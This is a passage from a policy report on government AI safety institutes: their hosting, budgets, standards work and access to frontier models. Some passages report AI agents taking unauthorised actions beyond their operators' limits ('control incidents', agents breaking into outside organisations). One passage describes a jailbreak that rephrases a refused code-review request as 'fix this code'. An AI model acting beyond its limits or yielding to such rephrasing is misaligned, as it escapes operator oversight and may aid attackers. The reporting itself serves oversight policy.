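Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by making more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. This is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers changed the length and speed of replies, not the number of claims alone. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to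 the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers or a control chatbot, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The 14.7-pence difference is more reliable than that ratio, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

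Most of the effect had faded by September 2026. Among people who answered again five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Because these results come from single conversations, they are little guide to what an AI companion or a long campaign could do. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

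The participants were also paid volunteers exchanging text with strangers. People might do better face to face, or with an audience that already trusts them. The researchers disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but this also stopped canvassers from using prepared answers.

The finding about accuracy is probably the most useful to a government. If people cannot tell true claims from false ones in a fast conversation, warning the public will achieve less than getting developers to make their models accurate. Outsiders can check the analysis because the data and code are public. However, AISI withheld most transcripts because they contain personal data and could help someone train a persuasive model. The British measures of October 2026 concerned cyberattacks and misbehaving agents, so persuasion research has not yet produced anything as visible.

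### Shared tools, grants and evidence

AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source in 2024. A tester writes a task in three parts: a dataset of questions or challenges, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. Another institute can test a different model with the same dataset and scorer, or translate the dataset into Swahili without changing the solver or scorer. Testers can use an extension called Inspect Cyber for agent tasks in cybersecurity.

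A new institute could start testing without writing its own software. It would still need computing power, access to closed models and test questions that the models have not seen. Teams that use the same software have to agree on settings such as token limits before they can compare their scores.

Grants let an institute draw on researchers it does not employ. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced the first grantees of its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. New partners had brought the project's total funding to £27 million. This kind of research may take years to affect a product or a law.

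The International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat the British institute has housed, reviews existing research. Its second edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio led the work, with input from more than 100 specialists, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. A panel of representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD advises Bengio. The report's *Second Key Update* (2025), an interim paper on safeguards and risk management, states that the panel gave only technical feedback. Britain can therefore help to organise the evidence without controlling the conclusions, which probably makes the report easier for other governments to use. Bengio said in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* that the gap between the pace of AI and society's ability to put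 effective safeguards in place "remains a critical challenge".

### From a test method to a formal standard

A standard is an agreed way of doing something. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) groups AI standards by purpose. Some define shared terms, some set out how an organisation should manage risk, some cover measurement and product testing, and some let different systems work together.

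A method for testing whether an AI agent stays within its instructions, for example, would start in one laboratory, where staff would identify its problems. Other institutes would then try it on different models and in different languages. If it worked there too, they could publish voluntary guidance.

The Network of institutes produced its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The post lists ten members, including Kenya. Such guidance is not binding, and the institutes can revise it whenever a new model shows that it is wrong.

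Turning the method into a formal international standard takes longer. The most established route for AI is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee works only on proposals from its members, so a national delegation would first have to propose the method and win approval for the project. The delegations, which have equal votes, would then negotiate a text by consensus. The committee typically revises a standard every five years but can begin sooner. Most readers have to pay for the published standard, which is a barrier for a small company or a public agency with little money.

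Companies can ignore a standard until a law refers to it, which may make it binding. The EU is taking this route by having European standards bodies write standards to support its AI Act.

If the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would double almost 13 times in the five years before a standard's typical revision. A standard that fixes a pass mark would soon be useless, but one that requires testers to report the checkpoint, the token limit, the number of attempts and any cheating would last much longer, because those details matter however capable the model is.

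Fort proposed three groupings of countries through which AI safety institutes could help set standards, and rated each for how quickly it could adapt, how widely others would accept its standards, and how much expertise it would have.

| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (ten countries and the EU) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
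| The US and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to and recovering from incidents |
| The wide membership of the ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The ratings are Fort's judgements, not measurements, and she intended the groupings to operate side by side. Her example for the widest group is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The example is weak because, as she reports elsewhere in the paper, NIST put interpretability among the topics that needed more basic research before anyone could standardise them.

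The case for the Seoul group has also weakened since 2024. Fort thought it suited standards that depend on shared values and a similar appetite for risk, but the US has since told its centre to guard against foreign regulation it considers burdensome. No African country was among the group's original signatories, whereas Egypt belongs to the ISO/IEC committee. An African government relying on these routes would have to choose between fast standards that others write and slow ones it can vote on. Contributing test results at the guidance stage may take fewer resources and influence both kinds of standards.

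The American centre's work on AI agents has produced guidance. NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026, and on 16 October the centre published ten voluntary practices for responding to such incidents with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies drew on existing guidance for cybersecurity incidents, the centre's experience of testing frontier models, and comments from a NIST consortium group that works on agents.

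The document also defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates with the agent. The definition would cover an agent that makes an unauthorised payment on its own initiative. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the definition excludes an agent that an attacker has tricked with a hidden instruction, since the attacker then counts as having instructed it. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

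Under the practices, developers should give agents only the access the task needs, build a quick way to stop them, and expect them to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. The practices also cover when to let an agent resume work and when to notify the government. They are voluntary, but any later reporting law would need common definitions, because regulators cannot count incidents that each company defines differently.

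### Tracing advice to a decision

Institutes give much of their advice to ministers in private, and their public reports often contain no advice. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, for example, described the trends report as "not intended to make policy recommendations". Measuring an institute's influence therefore requires comparing its findings with what ministers later did and the reasons they gave.

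On 12 October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that three ministers would lead the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems. AISI, the NCSC and the culture and digital department would work on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. The government would also amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss of control and AI-powered attacks, including through measures to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine noted that many details were still undecided.

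The government's reason for the first measure, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), was that the programme builds on two pilots that had helped to identify and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities across government. Narayan also cited a monitoring service that had helped to cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Government Cyber Coordination Centre used frontier AI to find over 400 software flaws in a series of internal events. These results show that AI can help defenders, but neither account credits them to AISI's research.

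AISI's connection with the measures on agents is easier to see, but it is still inferred. AISI published its report on the July incident in August, and two months later ministers gave AISI and the NCSC the job of preparing for such incidents. The report very likely played some part in this. But other agents had also broken into outside organisations that summer, and in the published accounts the government did not name AISI's findings as the reason for the measures or the amendments. Infosecurity Magazine wrote only that the plan "follows" a series of cases.

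Ministers can also influence the institute. On 22 September the prime minister committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. AISI published its priorities on 12 October as part of delivering that commitment. It wants to work with companies to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

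The NCSC's response to Zero Energy in December is a clearer example of a finding that reached a decision-maker. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer discussed the test by name when he advised organisations to update their risk analyses. However, his advice was itself based on other advice, and no organisation had to follow it.

### Advice without powers

Companies and ministers can ignore an adviser that has no powers. AISI's results partly support this objection. After two years of testing safeguards, AISI reported that basic attacks still worked on some very recent releases, and it attributed the differences between releases mainly to how much effort each company had put into its defences. Companies that wanted help had improved, but AISI could not make the others do the same. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has urged governments to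 introduce binding rules and set up international testing and verification, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*.

Defenders of the advisory model reply that companies show more to a body that cannot punish them. A developer that expects a fine has a reason to disclose only what the law requires, and its lawyers will probably review every answer before it is sent. The British government says AISI's close working relationships with developers have led to fixes before products were widely used.

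That is the government's account of its own policy, and it does not show that companies cooperate because of the lack of powers. Companies also get free testing from specialists who may know things they don't. They may cooperate partly to avoid a law, as Araujo and colleagues suggested. If so, the advisory model depends on the possibility of regulation and would work less well in a country with no realistic prospect of regulating.

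Voluntary access also depends on the company's home government. The Indian Express cited reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, and Narayan said in October that testing of the latest models was under way. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Legal powers might not have helped much, because even if Britain made testing a condition of selling a model there, a developer under pressure from Washington could delay its British release.

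A government could also keep the institute as an adviser and give enforcement to another body. The planned amendments to the British bill could lead to this arrangement if they oblige organisations to report serious incidents. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that whether such a duty succeeds would depend on which organisations it covers and how the law defines "frontier" and "incident". An institute could help to write those definitions without enforcing them. Companies might still share less with its staff if they expected every finding to reach the regulator, so the rules on what the two bodies can tell each other would need as much care as the reporting duty.

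## How existing institutes are set up and paid for

An institute that advises without legal powers depends heavily on the organisation that houses it. The host affects what the institute can pay its staff, who sees its findings first and how easily a new government can change its purpose. Governments have chosen very different hosts, including a ministry in London and a university in Singapore.

The table compares nine bodies. The British and American budget figures are from 2026. The other sums are from 2024 or earlier, and most come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison by the Brussels think tank CFG. These older figures show how governments funded the bodies at the start, and current budgets may differ. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

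| Jurisdiction | Host | Legal basis | Money and staff | Mandate | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Unit inside the science and technology ministry | Ministerial decision | About £66m a year; over three times the US centre's staff | Frontier testing, research on severe risks and criminal misuse | Technology secretary |
| US | Centre inside NIST, the measurement agency | Executive decision | $10m a year plus a loan; about a dozen staff in 2024 | Voluntary testing, standards, assessment of foreign AI | Commerce secretary, through NIST |
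| Japan | Office in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | – | Evaluation methods and guidance | Several ministries |
| South Korea | Unit in ETRI, a public electronics research institute | AI Basic Act allows for an institute | – | Evaluation, research, policy support | Science ministry, through ETRI |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation of an existing centre | S$50m set-up grant in 2022 | Testing, safe design, checks on AI-generated content | University and government funders |
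| Canada | Ministry programme with CIFAR, a research organisation | Government decision | C$50m over five years from 2024 | Evaluation and research | Its ministry |
| France | Coordination of existing public bodies | Government decision, no new legal entity | – | Evaluation, research and innovation | Central government |
| India | Hub with partner universities and institutes | Part of the government's IndiaAI programme | – | Research and tools for Indian conditions | IT ministry |
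| EU | Office inside the European Commission | Commission decision and the AI Act | €46.5m to set up; over 140 staff planned | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluation | European Commission |

### Inside a ministry or a measurement agency

The UK put its institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology but let it recruit and work more like a start-up. According to CFG, this approach drew on lessons from the Covid pandemic. Within 81 days, the taskforce that became the institute had published a progress report and hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier laboratories.

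Being inside a ministry also brings the institute close to decision-makers, and leaders with government connections can take a finding to the right office within a day. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025.

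Being run by a ministry makes the British institute less independent. Ministers renamed it and narrowed its remit in February 2025 without a vote in Parliament, and they could do so again. The same ministry also promotes the British AI industry. Professional Security reports that the October 2026 budget gave the institute an extra £120 million and gave £140 million to the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. A minister responsible for both has a reason to prefer favourable test results, though nobody has shown that this has affected any.

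The American centre is further from power, because its findings have to pass through an agency and a department before they reach the White House. Its host, NIST, has long experience of measurement, a reputation for neutrality and its own standards experts. The centre has offices in Washington and San Francisco, which probably helps it recruit near the main AI companies. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, apparently only days after the centre had tested the technology. Transformer reports that the centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

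Transformer also reports that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre. The choice of host can't explain the whole difference, because the British institute also has far more money and staff. The American centre has found serious flaws too, including the two in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

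Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the departments of Energy, State or War. They worry that the Commerce Department's main purpose, economic growth, could conflict with safety. The Department of Energy has national security laboratories and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing, so moving the centre there might help it test for dangerous capabilities. But the move would also separate it from the standards experts at NIST and probably make more of its work secret. The bill that the House science committee approved in June 2026 calls only for a study of the options.

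### Research hosts and shared institutes

South Korea and Singapore put their institutes in research organisations. South Korea's host, ETRI, is a large public laboratory for electronics and telecommunications. Singapore's government gave the role to an existing university centre in May 2024. Hosts like these already have engineers, computers and a payroll, and their researchers expect to publish. They also give the institute some independence from ministers. However, university staff seldom have security clearance, and ministers who need advice quickly are less likely to call a university than an office in their own building.

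Japan's institute is based in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which handles its administration, and several ministries help direct its work. This arrangement suits a body that mainly produces guidance, because ministries are more likely to use a document they helped write. It is less suited to urgent testing, because each additional ministry may have to agree.

France has gone furthest in avoiding a new organisation. In 2024 its AI Evaluation Center brought together Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, the national metrology laboratory. In early 2025 the government grouped these two with the national cybersecurity agency and a team of digital regulation specialists under the name INESIA, without creating a new legal entity. The arrangement was cheap and quick to announce, but each partner keeps its own budget and priorities and will probably put its own work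 first when specialists are scarce.

India uses a hub that divides research among universities and institutes across the country. Partners can work on different languages or methods, more than a single laboratory could easily cover. Araujo and colleagues noted in 2024 that Indian discussions of AI centred on health, education and agriculture, with safety as one concern among several. A hub can handle this broad agenda, but its staff have to make sure that tests from a dozen partners meet the same standard, and companies may hesitate to give so many people access to an unreleased model.

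Canada splits the work between a ministry, which pursues the government's own priorities, and CIFAR, which has funded Canadian AI research for years and supports independent researchers. The government gets access to leading academics without matching their salaries. But academics choose questions partly for scientific interest, and they can't set aside other work at short notice to test a model that a company plans to release next month.

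CFG suggests that institutions built from scratch seem to move faster than those that grow out of existing ones, but its examples only weakly support this. The UK started from scratch and moved quickly, but CFG describes the American and Japanese bodies, also new, as slower. Singapore adapted an existing centre and had red-teamed a frontier model by September 2024, while the EU office had not. There are few cases to compare, and money and political backing explain the UK's speed at least as well as its newness does.

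### What the budgets cover

Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that the British institute has an annual budget of about £66 million and received £240 million from the government in 2025. The larger sum is most likely a multi-year allocation from which the annual budget comes. The UK's 2025 spending review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, and £240 million would pay for about 3.6 years at £66 million a year.

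The older figure of "£100 million until 2030" could also be misread as a six-year total, which would come to only about £17 million a year. CFG's fuller account describes two separate commitments: an initial investment of more than £100 million, and a promise to keep annual funding at its 2024–25 level until 2030.

The government announced the additional £120 million on 24 October 2026, four days before the budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Neither this report nor Professional Security's account of the budget gives the period the money covers. The money would raise the institute's annual budget from £66 million to about £106 million if it were spread equally over three years, or to £186 million for a single year if it all came at once.

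The same budget funds other bodies whose work borders on the institute's, with £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, and £165 million for a biosecurity initiative. The institute can then concentrate on testing and research, but the British government will have to decide which body leads when a test reveals that an agent has already caused harm.

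In the US, Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the centre's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million, because it also received a $10 million loan, split over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology.

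The loan accounts for much of the disagreement in the press about the gap between the two countries. At about $1.33 to the pound, the British institute's £66 million is $88 million, almost six times the American budget with the loan (Transformer's figure) and nearly nine times the budget without it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives the American budget as about one-eighth of the British one. By any of these measures, the US centre is closer in budget to Canada's institute, which received an average of C$10 million a year (roughly US$7 million), even though most of the companies that build frontier models are American.

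A budget of $10 million pays for little. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed the centre's work under the president's AI Action Plan, which had given it seventeen tasks. Divided equally, $10 million would provide less than $600,000 for each. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the same budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

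Pay is a problem for every host. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that testing specialists could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the centre needed to attract them for "tours of duty". Short stays can bring in people who would never make a career in government, but the institute then has to replace them every few years and loses their knowledge of how the tests work. A Senate bill from February 2026 would widen the government's powers to hire technical experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The House bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" at the centre.

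The House bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reported that its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but then withdrew it. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Obernolte's broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Either bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

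A predictable budget can matter as much as a large one. Canada's institute started with a small budget, but its funding was roughly set for five years, long enough to offer a researcher a proper contract. The American centre's funding depends on a new decision by Congress each year.

### A centre without a statute

No act of Congress defines the American centre's duties, who may remove its director or when it must publish. Obernolte wants a statute mainly for continuity, and in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* he calls it "unhealthy" for each new administration to set up a new agency. Until a statute passes, officials can change the centre without Congress, as events in 2025 and 2026 showed.

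The centre's mandate changed first, when the commerce secretary rewrote it in a US Department of Commerce press statement in June 2025. By March 2026, a presentation from NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: the adoption of AI across the American economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. Two of the five are about spreading American products. The centre continued to test for dangerous capabilities, but the list does not mention this work separately, and it would fall under "secure deployment".

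The centre's leadership was just as easy to change. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became director after moving across the country and giving up his Anthropic shares. The administration removed him four days later. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, citing the Washington Post, reports that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the government was in dispute. A conflict of interest is a fair concern when someone tests a former employer's models, but Burns had already given up his shares, and people with the right skills nearly always come from one of the companies the centre tests. His removal may well discourage other qualified candidates from making the same sacrifice.

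Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting head.

The administration also limited what the centre could tell the public. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a web page section on the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation. In June, Transformer reports, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. NIST's list of the centre's publications nevertheless includes an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, and an item on GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, which came out on 14 August. It also includes the October guidance on AI incidents. The restriction may therefore have fallen mainly on assessments of American models, although the administration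 has not explained its policy.

By autumn it was unclear who was in charge of the centre. The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a Reuters summary published by CNA as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. This report relies on unnamed officials, as does the later Associated Press account of informal reporting to the White House. If both are accurate, the centre gained the access to decision-makers that it had lacked during the dispute over Mythos and Fable, but lost some of its distance from the president's political staff.

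A statute would solve only some of these problems. It could give the centre permanent duties, so that a commerce secretary could no longer change its purpose in a press statement. It would protect a director only if it limited the grounds for dismissal, and would protect publication only if it required the centre to publish. Supporters of a statute also disagree about what the centre should do. Obernolte values its evaluations as tools for the regulators of individual industries, whereas Kratsios told the same hearing in January 2026 that it should focus on standards.

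Setting up an institute without a dedicated law also has some advantages. The Biden administration could create the institute in months because it did not have to wait for Congress, where a version of the Senate bill cleared a committee in 2024 but went no further. The Trump administration could then adapt the institute to its own priorities instead of closing it. A law with "safety" in the title might have given the new administration more reason to withhold the institute's funding.

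The British institute has no statute either, but its experience has been very different. It has a budget for several years, and governments of both main parties have supported it. This suggests political support has mattered more than legal form so far. But a body that depends on such support is most vulnerable when its findings embarrass the government or an important company, and the UK institute has yet to face that test in public. South Korea's institute has a recognised place in law. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to operate a safety institute but still leaves much to the minister.

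### One office for 27 countries

The EU AI Office is the only body in the table that serves more than one country. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it by a decision in January 2024 and placed it in DG CONNECT, its department for digital policy. At launch the office had five units: regulation and compliance; AI safety; robotics and research excellence; innovation and policy coordination; and AI for the public good. Only the safety unit closely resembled a safety institute. The planned staff of more than 140 also included lawyers, economists and administrators, so that number is not comparable to the technical staff of the British or American body.

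The office's authority comes from the AI Act, an EU regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The Commission alone enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models, through the office. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, so Araujo and colleagues overstated the office's role when they wrote that it regulates the whole European AI market. Each member state has a representative on the European AI Board, which advises the Commission and helps countries apply the act consistently. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU.

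Small countries benefit most from this arrangement. Malta could hardly recruit a team to test frontier models, and a developer might ignore a request from a country of about half a million people. The office represents a market of roughly 450 million people and has legal powers to demand information and access. Developers also benefit because they deal with one office on these rules instead of 27.

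The office's funding is also collective. The first €46.5 million came from existing EU budgets rather than separate contributions from each government, so a member state that dislikes one of the office's findings can't respond by withdrawing its contribution. CFG expected the funding to remain stable because the office has a law to enforce, but did not know how large later budgets would be.

CFG nevertheless argues that the office "is not an AI Safety Institute". The Commission designed it to carry out the AI Act and gave it the role of a safety institute later, when governments agreed to form an international network of institutes. More than 100 days after launch, the office still had no head for its safety unit and no chief scientist. The US institute had hired Paul Christiano as head of AI safety within 74 days of its leadership's appointment. Delays of that length matter because the leading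 model changes every few months. However, these figures, from September 2024, measure how quickly each body started, not how well it tests models.

The office's two jobs may also conflict, if companies do disclose less to a body that can fine them. CFG suggests leaving enforcement to the office and giving risk assessment to a new scientific institution, perhaps a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory. But the two bodies would compete for the same few specialists, and the regulator would have to rely on the other body to check companies' claims. CFG itself accepts that keeping AI talent together makes sense.

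The European AI Office was able to serve 27 countries soon after its creation because the EU already had directly applicable law, a common budget and an executive with its own staff. Governments elsewhere could share a testing laboratory without these, but they would have to agree on who pays, who appoints the director and what happens when one member objects to a finding.

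## Who gives institutes access to models

An institute can test a closed model only if the developer gives it access. In most countries, developers do this by agreement and can withdraw access whenever they like. In 2026 the US government also began to influence which foreign testers could use American models, and even Britain, whose access had been unusually good, went without access to at least one.

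### What each kind of access permits

| Access | Tests it permits | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Question sets, agent tasks and red-teaming of the product as customers get it | Starts on release day; safeguards may block the abilities under test |
| Interface with safeguards reduced | Tests of dangerous capabilities, often before release | Gives little idea of how the finished product will behave |
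| Internal information | Checks on training, the design of safeguards and the company's own use of the model | The company chooses what to show |
| Downloadable weights | Capability tests, removal of safeguards, retraining and study of the model's inner workings | Excludes training data and the filters on the company's servers |

With either kind of interface, the model stays on the developer's computers. The developer can usually see the testers' questions and can end their access. Testers who download the weights can work on a machine with no internet connection and repeat an experiment as often as their computing power allows.

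Testers need documents, data and conversations with staff to learn how a developer trained a model and how much the company already relies on it, because they can't learn this by querying the model. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that the British and American institutes worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on the companies' safeguards in 2025, and that the developers provided deep access to their systems. Testers who know how a filter works can aim their attacks at its weak points.

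In 2026 Anthropic gave internal data and documents to METR, an American non-profit evaluator, so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed commercially sensitive passages from the report. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Pip White, who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, refused to give a parliamentary committee the full text and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December in a reply of the same title (Byrne, 2026).

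### Agreements with developers

By May 2026 the American centre, CAISI, had agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

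According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the developers give CAISI models before release, frequently with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI may test them in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part through a government taskforce on AI and national security. The developers get information they can use to improve their products.

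NIST said the centre had carried out more than 40 evaluations by that date, including some of unreleased models. If the count began with the first agreements, that is about two a month. The total is probably higher than the number of pre-deployment tests, because the agreements also cover assessments after release and other research. The announcement doesn't mention a duty to submit every new model or a minimum testing period.

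British agreements are voluntary too, and they have not always worked. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 MPs found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such testing at Bletchley Park. Access then improved. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government body outside the US to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

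Outsiders cannot tell how complete this access is. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, the minister said that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, the decisive role in judging AI's cyber risks. Officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross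 it. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model still under development would count as covered. If it would, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. That release may come well before the public one. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

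The order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. But *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that voluntary arrangements tend to become expected practice once most of an industry joins them. It adds that developers outside the US may hesitate to submit a model to an American intelligence agency for classified testing.

On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework was ready by its deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date on which companies would begin using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still secret on 9 September, when *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI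 transparency concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reported that prominent organisations on the left and the right had asked for its release.

A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that the order contains no public definition of a covered model and that no established criteria existed for choosing trusted partners. The paper also objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, act as outside assessors.

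The usual reasons for keeping test questions secret do not justify hiding the start date or the rules for choosing partners. Those rules also matter abroad, because if the US government helps decide who gets early access to a model, a foreign institute may need approval from both that government and the developer.

### The British dispute of September and October 2026

The US government had already cut off foreign users once that summer. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic withdrew the models from all customers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Two weeks later Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some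 US companies* reported.

The technical grounds were disputed. Officials had learned of a jailbreak that might help criminals carry out cyberattacks. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to assess the research, found that Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". She argued in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* that nobody could block such requests without making the models worse at repairing software.

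On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given the model to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report, some British officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but this was unconfirmed.

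On 9 September an opposition leader raised the report with Prime Minister Andy Burnham in the House of Commons, and Burnham replied in general terms about AI and national security. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap that month in a letter to Byrne. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US" had access to Mythos 5.1 when it was released. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter.

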